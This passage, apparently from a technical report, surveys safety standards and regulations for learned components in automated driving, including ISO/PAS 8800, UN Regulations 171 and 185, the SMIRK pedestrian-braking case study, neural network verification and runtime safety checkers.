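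Independence is hard to show. Two networks that learned from the same recordings may miss the same people, and two stacks on one chip, as in NVIDIA's design, may stop together. Engineers can't multiply two small probabilities and call the result ASIL D, because an ASIL is not a failure rate. They would need evidence that the parts fail in different situations. ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions, and a network that misreads a clear image has not malfunctioned. A decomposition valid under the standard may therefore give no protection against the errors that matter most in a network.

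### When nothing is broken

ISO 21448 covers the same full braking when the cause is, for instance, a steel bridge whose radar echo looks like a stopped lorry. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such errors and sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They then search for unknown hazardous situations and reduce the risk in known ones. They can do this by improving the detector, having a second sensor confirm the object, or narrowing the operational design domain, as Waymo did when it stopped driving on freeways nationwide after California's ban.

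ISO 21448 has no equivalent of the ASIL. A company has to set its own acceptance criterion, such as no more than one false full-braking event in a million hours, and defend it. The standard suits neural networks better than ISO 26262 does because it does not assume readable code, but it leaves more to the company's judgement. It applies to emergency-braking systems and to SAE Levels 1 to 5.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 for their insufficiencies. A company has to build a safety argument for its own project, with evidence for each claim. The document has no detailed list of requirements for an acceptably safe network because, ISO explains, uses of AI are too varied and the technology is changing too fast for such a list to be possible.

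The most useful addition in ISO/PAS 8800 is probably its treatment of data. It gives a dataset its own life cycle, with requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance, much as ISO 26262 does for software. This matters because a review of the code in the car can miss choices about data, as it would have missed comma's filter on low-speed frames.

It covers AI systems that only tune an engine, which ISO 21448 does not cover. It also applies when AI is the safety mechanism, so it would cover a learned runtime checker and possibly Waymo's "AI-based" validation layer. ISO considers ISO 26262 sufficient for some simple AI technology. A fitted brake table that an engineer can print and check may qualify.

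However, there is a gap in how training is covered. ISO excludes the development of AI outside the vehicle and gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, though ISO/PAS 8800 does have a section on confidence in the tools used for training. At comma, a large network generates the video in which a smaller one learns to drive. The larger network seems to be covered only indirectly, even though its errors may end up in the car.

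### Standards for the whole system

ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems at Levels 3 and 4. One of its annexes applies the ideas in ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems, so a company can use ISO/TS 5083 to work out what the whole car must achieve and ISO/PAS 8800 to build the safety argument for each neural network. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the analysis of vehicle-level hazards to the other standards.

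UL 4600, a standard from the American standards body UL whose original drafting Koopman led, lists topics and common mistakes that a safety case for an autonomous product must address, including machine learning, maintenance and the work of remote staff. It also requires an independent assessment. The standard does not set a pass mark for driving performance, so a thorough safety case can still describe a car that drives badly, although it should make the weaknesses easier to find.

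| Document | Edition | What it covers | Where it matters most in the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Malfunctions of electronics and software | Controllers, brakes, steering, written rules, and the chips and code that run networks |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Inadequate performance or specification without a fault | Perception, prediction and planning, both learned and written |
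| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | Both kinds of problem in AI systems | Networks in the car, including learned checkers, and their training data |
| ISO/TS 5083 | First, 2025 | Safety of Level 3 and 4 systems | The whole driving system |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | The contents of a safety case | The whole product and the way a company operates it |

ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", a type of document that needs less agreement than a full international standard. ISO already marks it as due for revision.

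### The UN rules for driverless cars

The UN forum adopted its driverless rules on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules consist of two texts with the same technical basis. UN Regulation 185 is for the European Union, Japan, South Korea and others that approve each type of vehicle before its manufacturer can sell it. Countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Each country decides whether to put it into national law, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

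Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. If more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will fail. Otherwise, it can take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest, although UN News expected this to take about a month. The EU also has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended in March.

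Under the UN rules, a driverless system has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer supports its claim to meet this standard with a safety case, and outside assessors audit its safety management system, meaning the way it assigns responsibility, finds risks and corrects them. The manufacturer has to test the car in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and show that the simulation is credible. After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer has to monitor it and report serious events.

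The rules contain few fixed tests. Japan's representative told the forum in March that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Even the comparison with a careful human driver is flexible. Draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises calls this driver a "technology-neutral comparator" and lets each manufacturer explain how it applies the idea. One company might use crash data from real drivers, and another a model of how a good driver behaves. This flexibility is sensible while nobody knows the best method, but it means two approved cars may have met quite different standards.

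The drafts did mention artificial intelligence. CLEPA and OICA's *ADS* (2025), a paper from the associations of parts suppliers and carmakers, proposed clarifying the statement on its use. But the forum still has to decide whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. Japan raised this in October 2026, in a paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Japan was concerned that people have little insight into how such systems reach decisions, that the systems' behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of a crash. It proposed identifying the problems first, then discussing possible requirements, and only then changing the text.

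SAE proposed guidance that would require a manufacturer to analyse the root cause of any collision involving the system during its road tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the system played a part in the crash, the manufacturer would also have to show that it had dealt with the factors involved before it could get approval. The guidance would apply to both modular software and single networks. For Uber's modular software, an engineer could point to the discarded tracking history. For a single network, the company might only be able to show that the retrained version no longer crashes in similar situations, and it is unclear whether an authority would accept this evidence.

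The wording of the rules can leave gaps in a specification. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". According to GlobalAutoRegs, the experts replied that the draft already listed animal behaviours in an annex, and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the decision. Autoware's run-out module ignores deer by default because of a similar choice about which object classes to include.

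Suppliers may eventually be able to get a driving system approved separately from the car, an idea the United Kingdom set out in October. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this could avoid repeating the same assessment for every model that uses the system. But the requirements are hard to divide, because braking distance depends on the car as well as the software. A supplier might also withhold information that the carmaker needs.

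### The UN rules for driver assistance

UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems that control both steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. It came into force in September 2024, and 61 countries and other parties apply it, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2025). UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) describes its provisions as "technologically neutral", but several of them are easier to satisfy with hand-written code.

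Some requirements state what the system "shall" do, and an authority can test these on a track. Others state what it "shall be designed to" do, because driving tests alone can't show whether the system meets them. For example, the system has to be designed to respond to traffic lights and stop signs where they are relevant to a manoeuvre. An authority checks such a requirement by assessing the design, including its control strategies. If the planner is hand-written, this can mean reading its rule for stop signs. If the planner has no such rule, the authority would have to look at the training data, the reward and the test results.

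The manufacturer also has to list every input and describe how each one affects the system's behaviour. For textbook adaptive cruise control, the list might contain the gap, two speeds and the driver's chosen setting, and a single formula describes their effects. Tesla can name the several cameras that send video to its network, but it can't say what each pixel does. An authority will presumably accept a description at the level of whole sensors, which would satisfy the wording but provide much less information.

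Regulation 171 covers the kind of failure typical of a neural network. The manufacturer's analysis must include situations in which a system without faults creates a risk because it misinterprets its surroundings, which is the main subject of ISO 21448. The authority's own fault test is closer to ISO 26262. It simulates a failure in at least one unit and checks the response, but it does not simulate several failures at once, so it would not reveal a common-cause failure.

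Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must report any crash it learns of if the system was on in the five seconds beforehand and the crash either set off the airbags or injured someone badly enough to need medical help. It must then investigate whether the system contributed. At least once a year, it must also report on matters such as the distance driven and how often the system switched itself off.

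Proposed amendments that the working group sent to a vote in June 2026 would let driver-assistance systems start manoeuvres themselves away from motorways. Norway thought the amendments might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, and China asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) records. The chair of the task force replied that each version had added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. China's question still seems fair, because a rule that relies on drivers to supervise the system needs evidence that they do.

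### Approving a retrained network

Countries that approve vehicles before sale also need a way to handle updates. UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have a system for managing software updates. The UK's approval authority audits this system and interviews the people involved, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. For each update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects an existing approval, as itemis' *UNECE R156* explains. Under Regulation 171, the authority can then accept the change, or require more tests or a new approval.

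A manufacturer can often compare two versions of hand-written code to show that a change is limited. It can't make the same argument from the parameter file of a retrained network, so it has to test the old behaviour again.

According to a draft UN document on AI in vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs), regulated safety systems do not learn while on the road, and retraining produces a new version. The manufacturer has to verify, validate and assess this version again, then release it under Regulation 156. In 2022, the working group similarly considered that a new version of AI software relevant to an approval was itself subject to approval (GlobalAutoRegs, *Views on Artificial Intelligence*).

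In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that an authority audit how a company manages its data, training, tests and changes, rather than having to approve each new model, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Companies could then correct dangerous behaviour sooner, but the authority would depend on the companies' own tests to catch a bad update. Waymo's school-bus failures are a reason for caution, since they began after a new prediction method affected an older feature. An audit might have judged Waymo's process for testing updates to be good and still missed this interaction.

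### The United States

American manufacturers certify that their cars meet the federal safety standards and do not need government approval before selling them. NHTSA can investigate later and seek a recall if it finds a defect. The same rules cover software updates, so Waymo and Tesla can retrain a network and send it to their cars without asking NHTSA first. States can require their own permits for driverless cars and restrict what those cars may do, as California's motor vehicle department did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless service from freeways.

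As of May 2026, no federal safety rule specifically for driverless systems was in force, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says the United States is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of the UN template, or explain in writing why it can't. In July, NHTSA also began updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases, remote assistance and driving through construction zones among the possible topics, and public comments are open until July 2027.

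As issued in 2024, NHTSA's rule on automatic emergency braking required new cars and light trucks to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in tests at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and to brake for pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Most manufacturers had until September 2029 to comply. The tests measure what the car does, so the same requirements apply whether it uses a neural network or a radar program.

The rule also has two tests for unintended braking, one in which the car drives over a steel plate and one in which it drives between two parked cars. In both, the car travels at 50 mph (80 km/h) and must not brake automatically by more than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²). These situations are well-known causes of false alarms, so a clear pass mark for them is useful. But a network could pass both tests and still brake for a shadow under a bridge. A manufacturer that follows ISO 21448 would have to look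 for that kind of failure, while American law mostly relies on NHTSA to find the defect after drivers complain.

### China

China is making more of its standards mandatory. GB 44721:2026, its standard for Level 3 and 4 systems, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative explained in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) that the country based the standard on the draft UN template but planned to add more detailed provisions.

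The rules for a safe stop are detailed. When a Level 3 driver fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and aim for a stop at the roadside, out of the way of traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes a roadside stop unsafe. It must switch on its hazard lights, and the driver can't reactivate the system until the car is restarted. These rules specify the car's behaviour, whether a neural network or hand-written code produces it. A manufacturer could implement the hazard lights and the restart condition in a few lines of code, but choosing a safe place to stop depends on perception.

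In January 2026, China was still developing a national counterpart to Regulation 171 for driver assistance. It has also drafted a mandatory version of its emergency-braking standard, which used to be voluntary. Software updates are covered by a mandatory standard, GB 44496-2024, which resembles UN Regulation 156. Since 2025, manufacturers have also had to register updates with the authorities before sending them to cars. A Chinese regulator may therefore know about a retrained network before it reaches the road, whereas NHTSA may first learn of one from a recall report.

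## What evidence can be had for a learned component?

The value of testing a neural network depends on how engineers write the requirement, choose the test data and count the mistakes. Engineers can also prove some properties of networks, but for camera images the proofs mostly cover small changes to single pictures. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for evidence from a series of steps that starts with a written requirement and continues after the car goes on sale.

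SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians and runs only in a simulator, is an unusually complete public example. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues describe it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) and released its code, data and safety case. They followed AMLAS, a University of York method that calls for 34 pieces of evidence. When SMIRK's radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network checks whether the object resembles the training data, and written rules apply a sanity check. If the first network finds a pedestrian and both checks pass, the car brakes as hard as it can.

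### Requirements and data

Engineers can test a requirement like "detect pedestrians" only after putting it into numbers. Borg and colleagues wrote six numerical requirements for SMIRK's pedestrian recognition. They allowed misses in up to 7% of images within 50 metres, but false detections in only 0.1% of images. Their hazard analysis helps explain why the limit on false detections is stricter. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses, but has no chance to counteract sudden full braking triggered by a false detection.

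Defining failure with numbers like these does not show that the limits are strict enough. Borg and colleagues took one of their limits, 93% accuracy within 80 metres, from an example in the AMLAS guidance rather than deriving it from an acceptable number of deaths. They then checked that SMIRK worked with it.

The data specification lists what the images must include. SMIRK's specification covers walking speeds from standing still to 15 km/h, distances from 10 to 100 metres, and every angle from which the camera can see an upright person. It also limits a labelled box to at most 10% larger than the pedestrian inside it. To meet the specification, Borg and colleagues scripted 616 scenarios for each of eight simulated figures. A reviewer can check the images against this list, but the list may be incomplete. The simulator's catalogue had no female road workers and no girls, so neither appears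 in the data.

### Misses that come in runs

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames, and the car fails to brake in time only if the detector misses her in five frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of five in a row is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. But if they have a cause that persists, such as unusual clothing or glare, one miss makes the next four almost certain, and the probability stays near 10⁻². The detector scores 99% on a frame-by-frame test in both cases, although the car is about 100 million times as likely to fail to brake in time in the second.

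Real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) gives the example of a distant black car that reflects too little LiDAR light to be detected, and proposes that a tracker should treat "detectable" as a state that an object can stay in or leave. In the simplest version, persistence is described by one number, the probability that a miss is followed by another miss. If that probability is 90% and the overall miss rate is 1%, the probability of five misses in a row is 0.01 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.7%.

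The difference grows with longer runs of misses. In a safety-case example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker drops a stopped car after nine straight misses, and five more lead to a crash. If misses are independent with a probability of 1% each, the probability of fourteen in a row is 10⁻²⁸, but it rises to about 0.25% if each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) similarly found, in tests of a car following another vehicle, that the length of detection gaps affected collisions far more than the share of frames with a detection.

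Frame accuracy is therefore a poor guide to safety until engineers have measured how misses cluster. They can group frames into encounters with one person and record the longest run of misses in each. They can also write requirements about sequences of frames, and *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) provides a formal language for doing so. For example, an engineer can require that a detected car's bounding box overlap itself by at least 10% across three frames.

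Correlation also shrinks the test set. If each encounter has m frames and the correlation between them is ρ, then N frames are worth only about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 encounters of 100 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, the 100,000 frames are worth about 1,980.

### Training and held-out tests

Borg and colleagues trained the detector on three of the eight figures. They then set its score threshold at 0.448, which kept false detections within the limit on images they had set aside from the same three figures. A record of these choices lets someone else repeat the training, but it does not show that the detector works, because a network can do well on its training images and badly on new ones.

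That evidence has to come from held-out data. The developers ran their own tests on two more human figures. Engineers who had not worked on the detector tested it on the last three: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. This final set had 208,884 images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the check for unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
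| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% (see below) | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| Position error within 80 m | At most 50 cm | Largest error 12.8 cm | Not reported separately |

The sixth requirement, a speed of at least 10 images a second, was easy to meet, since the slowest image took 52 milliseconds.

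Borg and colleagues calculated the 96.1% by dividing by all the images, including about 5,900 with no pedestrian, which is why it seems to contradict the very low miss rate. The written requirement allows at most 1% of sequences to have more than one miss, but the table of results allows 3%. The complete component scored 2.3%, which is within the table's limit but fails the written requirement. Borg and colleagues nevertheless concluded that SMIRK met every requirement.

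SMIRK's misses tended to occur together. Without the check for unfamiliar objects, the detector missed 210 of about 152,000 images of pedestrians within 80 metres, or 0.14%. If those misses were independent, about 10 × 0.0014², or 0.002%, of five-frame sequences would contain two or more. The actual share was 0.13%, about 70 times as high.

Testing by subgroup shows where misses concentrate. The detector missed 165 of the 1,031 pedestrians (16%) touching the edge of the image, who were usually entering or leaving the camera's view. It also missed exactly 165 pedestrians within 50 metres, so the two counts probably come from the same images. Someone who steps out close to the car enters the view at the edge, so this group matters more than its small share of the images suggests.

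Held-out tests establish a failure rate for situations like those in the test set. SMIRK's final test set has many images, but as evidence about how the detector handles people it has never seen, it is closer to a sample of three. The backgrounds varied even less, since little changed in the simulator except the clouds.

### Robustness and unfamiliar inputs

In a robustness test, engineers change the input in ways they expect on the road, such as darkening an image or hiding someone's legs, and measure how quickly performance falls. This can reveal a weakness before it causes a failure in use, but only for changes that someone thought to try. SMIRK's robustness requirements cover pose, size and appearance, but only for upright people within 50 metres, so its safety case does not cover someone lying in the road.

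Engineers can also try to detect inputs that differ from anything in training. SMIRK does this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder reconstructs familiar things well and unfamiliar things badly, so SMIRK rejects an object if the reconstruction error exceeds 0.004. Among the simple shapes that stood in for false alarms, the detector mistook some pyramids for pedestrians, and the autoencoder rejected all of them.

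But the autoencoder also rejected people, which raised the number of misses within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. All the additional misses were within 50 metres, and about 92% of them involved the construction worker, probably because nobody in the training data was dressed like him. This is the unusual-clothing case from the calculation above, but here a safety mechanism causes it. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it whatever later images show, so one mistake can stop it from braking for a person at all.

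The fault is partly in how SMIRK responds to an unfamiliar object. An autoencoder detects only that something looks different from the training data, and engineers have to decide what the car should do about it. SMIRK doesn't brake, which suits a system designed mainly to avoid false alarms, but a driverless car might slow down instead. Borg and colleagues also had to switch the autoencoder off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably tell people from cylinders.

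### Tests of the whole system and monitoring after release

Tests of the complete SMIRK system did not expose the problem with the construction worker. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity every time, and it also passed when the testers repeated each encounter with slightly different parameter values. Only eight of these 50 tests used the construction worker. Passing all eight is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 31%.

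The pass criterion was also weak, because SMIRK only had to begin braking to meet it. In one test that SMIRK passed, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 m/s (58 km/h) to 15.99 m/s before hitting her. SMIRK did not brake falsely in thirteen tests with simple shapes, but an empty road with a cone on it is a much easier test than a street full of signs, shadows and shop dummies.

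After release, a company can monitor how often its cars meet conditions missing from the test data, and how the network performs in them. But a detector that misses a pedestrian usually leaves no record of her, so something else has to reveal the miss, such as a second sensor, a driver who brakes, or offline software that finds her in later frames. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024) uses the movement of pixels between images to check whether a sequence of detections is consistent, and flags a pedestrian who seems to vanish. This can't help if the detector never found her. Monitoring also finds faults only after the car has exposed people to them. SMIRK has no monitoring evidence because it is a simulated system.

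### Safety cases for cars that take instructions

Vision-language-action models, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo, take in text as well as images, so a passenger may be able to tell the car to overtake or reverse. This creates a hazard that SMIRK does not have. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) offers two reusable templates for arguing that the car handles instructions safely. One is for arguing that it rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it accepts safe ones. Both divide the claim by situation, such as junctions, lane changes or reversing, so that each smaller claim can have its own evidence.

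Yu and colleagues applied the templates to SimLingo, a research model that drives in a simulator using only a camera. The templates help a company find gaps in its argument, such as when it has tested instructions at junctions but not while reversing. They also make explicit that the same instruction can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another.

Yu and colleagues leave the hardest claims unproved, deferring inconsistent perception, uncertainty, and ambiguous or hostile instructions to future work. Yet the argument about instructions depends on an argument about perception. If a passenger tells the car to reverse while a child is standing behind it, the car can reject the instruction for the right reason only if it has detected the child. Their procedure attaches evidence from the system's own documents to each of the smallest claims, but sets no standard for how strong that evidence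 must be. A company could complete the template and still have less evidence about how often its network misses people than there is for SMIRK's.

### What formal verification proves

Formal verification tries to prove that every input in a set gives an acceptable output, including inputs that nobody tests. Engineers describe the set mathematically and state what the output must satisfy. A program then searches for a proof or for an input that violates the requirement.

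The usual method is bound propagation, which carries ranges through the network one layer at a time. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2a − b), where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must be between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this for every neuron gives a range that must contain the network's output. The ranges are often too wide, because the method doesn't fully track how neurons depend on one another, so a failed proof does not mean the network is unsafe. The program can split the input set into smaller pieces and try again, which gives tighter ranges but takes longer.

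An annual competition shows what this can achieve. In 2025 it had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 there were 11 teams and 30 sets, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winning program's results include these:

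| Network | Values in each input | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small object detector | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | About 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that proofs are sometimes possible for a large network. But each of those 18 proofs covers a single photograph and a limited change to some or all of its pixels. Similarly, each of the object detector's proofs shows that if the network finds an object in one image of 52 by 52 pixels, it will still find it after any small change to the pixel values. SMIRK's camera images have more than 130 times as many values. *LipSSD* (2026) notes that formal verification does not yet work for large object detectors.

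The remaining gap is in the specification, so a faster computer would not close it. To prove that the detector finds the pedestrian in every image that contains one, an engineer would have to define the set of all such images by their pixel values, and that definition would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector. The sets that people can define are small regions around known images, and a region may leave out the same pedestrian one step further to the left.

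The aircraft network does not have this problem. Its five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so an engineer can write "the other aircraft is close and straight ahead" as ranges of numbers. The same approach could work in a car for a small learned controller whose inputs are a distance and two speeds.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, found a way to write a more realistic set for images. They took a clear image and a foggy one from the same position in a simulator and considered every blend of the two:

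x(s) = clear + s × (foggy − clear), with s from 0 to 1

The set now depends on one number instead of thousands of pixels. They did the same for night and low sun, and computed bounds on the output of four small steering networks, the largest with about 102,000 neurons. To decide what counts as unsafe, they used the sideways distance that a steering error δ produces if it lasts for T seconds:

y = v²T²δ / 2L

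Here v is the speed and L is the wheelbase. At 32 km/h, with 67 cm to spare on each side, the largest acceptable error was about 0.8 degrees.

For one network, the bounds looked safe at both ends of the range, but the worst case was in between. Tests in clear weather and in full fog could both pass and miss it, which gives the proof a real advantage over testing a few conditions. The proof still covers only blends at the recorded camera positions, and a blend may not look like light fog. The networks controlled only the steering, and the speed was constant. The method could not handle rain, because the simulator draws it differently each time. Ghalan and colleagues think the difficulty of describing such disturbances limits the method more than the mathematics of the proof does.

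A proof also depends on the program that produces it. In the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 programs, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers scored as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues suggest eventually requiring each program to output a proof that other software can check.

### Without readable outputs

Most of the evidence for SMIRK depends on its detector producing boxes that engineers can compare with the right answer. A network that turns images directly into a trajectory has no such output, and there is rarely one right trajectory. A common test measures how far the planned path is from the path a human took. If the human left a cyclist 1.5 metres of room, a path that leaves 2 metres and one that leaves 1 metre get the same score, though the second is much more dangerous. Guan and colleagues conclude that such tests alone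 provide limited evidence of safe driving.

Engineers could instead count how often the car plans to stop when a pedestrian is present, but the car might be responding to something else, such as a shadow beside the pedestrian.

Auxiliary outputs, such as a list of objects, restore part of this evidence. Suppose that in 10,000 tests with a pedestrian in the way, the list includes the pedestrian 9,990 times but the car plans to stop only 9,900 times. In at least 90 cases, the network detected the pedestrian and still planned to continue. More images of pedestrians might not help in those cases, so the engineers should look at how the network plans.

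Engineers can check whether the list and the trajectory respond to the same things by editing the pedestrian out of a recording, as in a crash investigation, and seeing whether both change. They can test a written explanation the same way. If a model's text gives a cyclist as the reason for slowing down, the model should no longer slow down once the cyclist is edited out. Guan and colleagues include the link between a model's language and its actions among the field's open problems, so for now an explanation is more useful as a clue for engineers than as evidence in a safety case.

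### After retraining

Earlier test results and proofs do not carry over to a retrained network, and a better average score can hide new failures. Suppose the old detector failed in 100 of 10,000 test encounters and the new one fails in 80. The new one might have corrected 70 of the old failures and introduced 50 others. If most of those 50 involve construction workers, the update has made the car more dangerous for them. The overall improvement may also be due to chance. The detectors disagree in 120 encounters, and if they were equally good, the difference between corrected and new failures would have a standard deviation of about √120, or 11. The observed difference of 20 is less than two standard deviations, just short of the usual 95% threshold.

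Engineers should therefore compare the versions on each encounter, not just in total, and repeat the subgroup tests. They also need to reset thresholds such as SMIRK's 0.448, because that score may mean something different when the new network produces it. The requirements and test scripts remain useful, and rerunning a proof may be quick. Ghalan and colleagues' calculation for a whole road took minutes on one graphics processor.

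Held-out data becomes weaker evidence with reuse, however. If engineers study the failures in a test set and choose the next version partly because it corrects them, the set gradually becomes training data. After several updates, the score may be rising only because the network has adapted to the test. A company needs new encounters for each important release, preferably ones its developers have not seen.

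The module-by-module checking that Ullrich and colleagues describe reduces how much must be rechecked after a change, as long as each new part meets its specification. This works only if the specification includes everything the other parts rely on. A retrained detector might miss pedestrians in fewer frames but in longer runs, and a tracker that used to bridge the gaps would then start to lose them. The detector could still meet a specification that sets only per-frame accuracy.

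## Can a separate checker make a learned driver safe?

Tests and proofs miss many of a network's mistakes, so engineers often add a runtime checker to catch them while the car is driving. In simulation, these checkers prevent many crashes. But a checker works only if it has accurate information about the road and the car still has a safe alternative. A checker that intervenes too readily can also leave the car stuck.

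### The Simplex architecture

Most of these designs follow the Simplex architecture. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as a design in which a verified baseline controller takes over from a high-performance controller when the system is close to becoming unsafe. In a self-driving car, the high-performance controller is usually a learned planner. It proposes a trajectory, and a checker tests it against written conditions. If the trajectory fails, a fallback, such as braking to a stop, replaces it.

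The checker has to act while the fallback can still prevent a crash. Suppose the fallback brakes in a straight line at 6 m/s², the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, and the checker runs every 0.1 seconds. From 50 km/h, the car needs 16.1 metres to stop and covers another 4.2 metres during the two delays. If the nearest obstacle is more than about 20 metres ahead, the checker can accept any trajectory that does not speed the car up. If the obstacle is closer, the checker has to reject every trajectory that does not start braking at once.

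This design makes the safety argument much smaller. Engineers have to show that the checker, the fallback and the switching mechanism work, but they don't have to prove anything about the planner and can retrain it without repeating the argument.

However, the argument covers only the conditions that the checker tests. Waymo reported no collisions when its cars passed stopped school buses, so a checker that tested only for collisions would probably have accepted those trajectories. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* notes that most work in this area focuses on collisions, road boundaries and whether a manoeuvre is feasible. The paper's checker also tests whether a command would still let the vehicle reach its checkpoints and stay out of restricted areas.

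### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking is the oldest checker of this kind in ordinary cars, though it checks a human driver instead of a learned planner. In the textbook version, the system calculates the time to collision by dividing the distance to the object ahead by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car travelling at 50 km/h towards a stopped vehicle 28 metres ahead has a time to collision of 2 seconds. The system brakes when this time falls below a threshold, for example 1 second.

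A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant deceleration a can avoid hitting a stopped vehicle only if the time to collision is at least v/(2a) when braking starts. At 9 m/s², this is about 0.8 seconds from 50 km/h and just over 1.5 seconds from 100 km/h. If the threshold for braking is 1 second, the car stops in time from 50 km/h, but from 100 km/h it hits the vehicle at about 59 km/h.

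Raising the threshold to 1.6 seconds would prevent that crash but also cause needless braking. A driver who swerves at 5 m/s² can move 2 metres sideways in 0.9 seconds, so a driver 1.6 seconds from a collision may still be about to steer round the vehicle. Designers therefore limit the system, which typically brakes only when a crash is very close, leaves the steering alone and lets the driver override it.

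Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, put a similar brake underneath a learned planner in simulation. A forward radar triggers full braking if the time to collision stays below a threshold for several updates in a row, which filters out brief false echoes. The radar also limits the car's speed v whenever it is closing on an object, so that the car can stop before reaching it:

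vT + v²/2a ≤ d − d₀

Here d is the distance to the object, T is the response time (0.4 seconds), a is the braking deceleration (4 m/s²), and d₀ is a margin (2 metres). With an object 28 metres ahead, the limit is 12.9 m/s, or 46 km/h. A car at 50 km/h would already have to slow down slightly, well before an ordinary emergency brake would respond.

Time to collision also does not account for what the vehicle ahead might do next. If one car follows 5 metres behind another and both are travelling at 100 km/h, the time to collision is infinite because the gap is not closing.

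### A safe following distance

Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules account for sudden braking by the car in front. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) derives the minimum gap between the cars from the distance each needs to stop.

The rear car starts at speed v. During its response time ρ it may accelerate at up to a, so it covers at most vρ + aρ²/2 and reaches v + aρ. It then brakes at b or harder, which takes at most another (v + aρ)²/2b. The front car starts at speed u, brakes at no more than c and covers at least u²/2c. The gap has to make up the difference:

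d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2c

Comparing where the cars stop is enough because c is larger than b, which means the front car slows down faster. Once the two cars have the same speed, the gap shrinks until both have stopped, so it is smallest either at the start or at the end.

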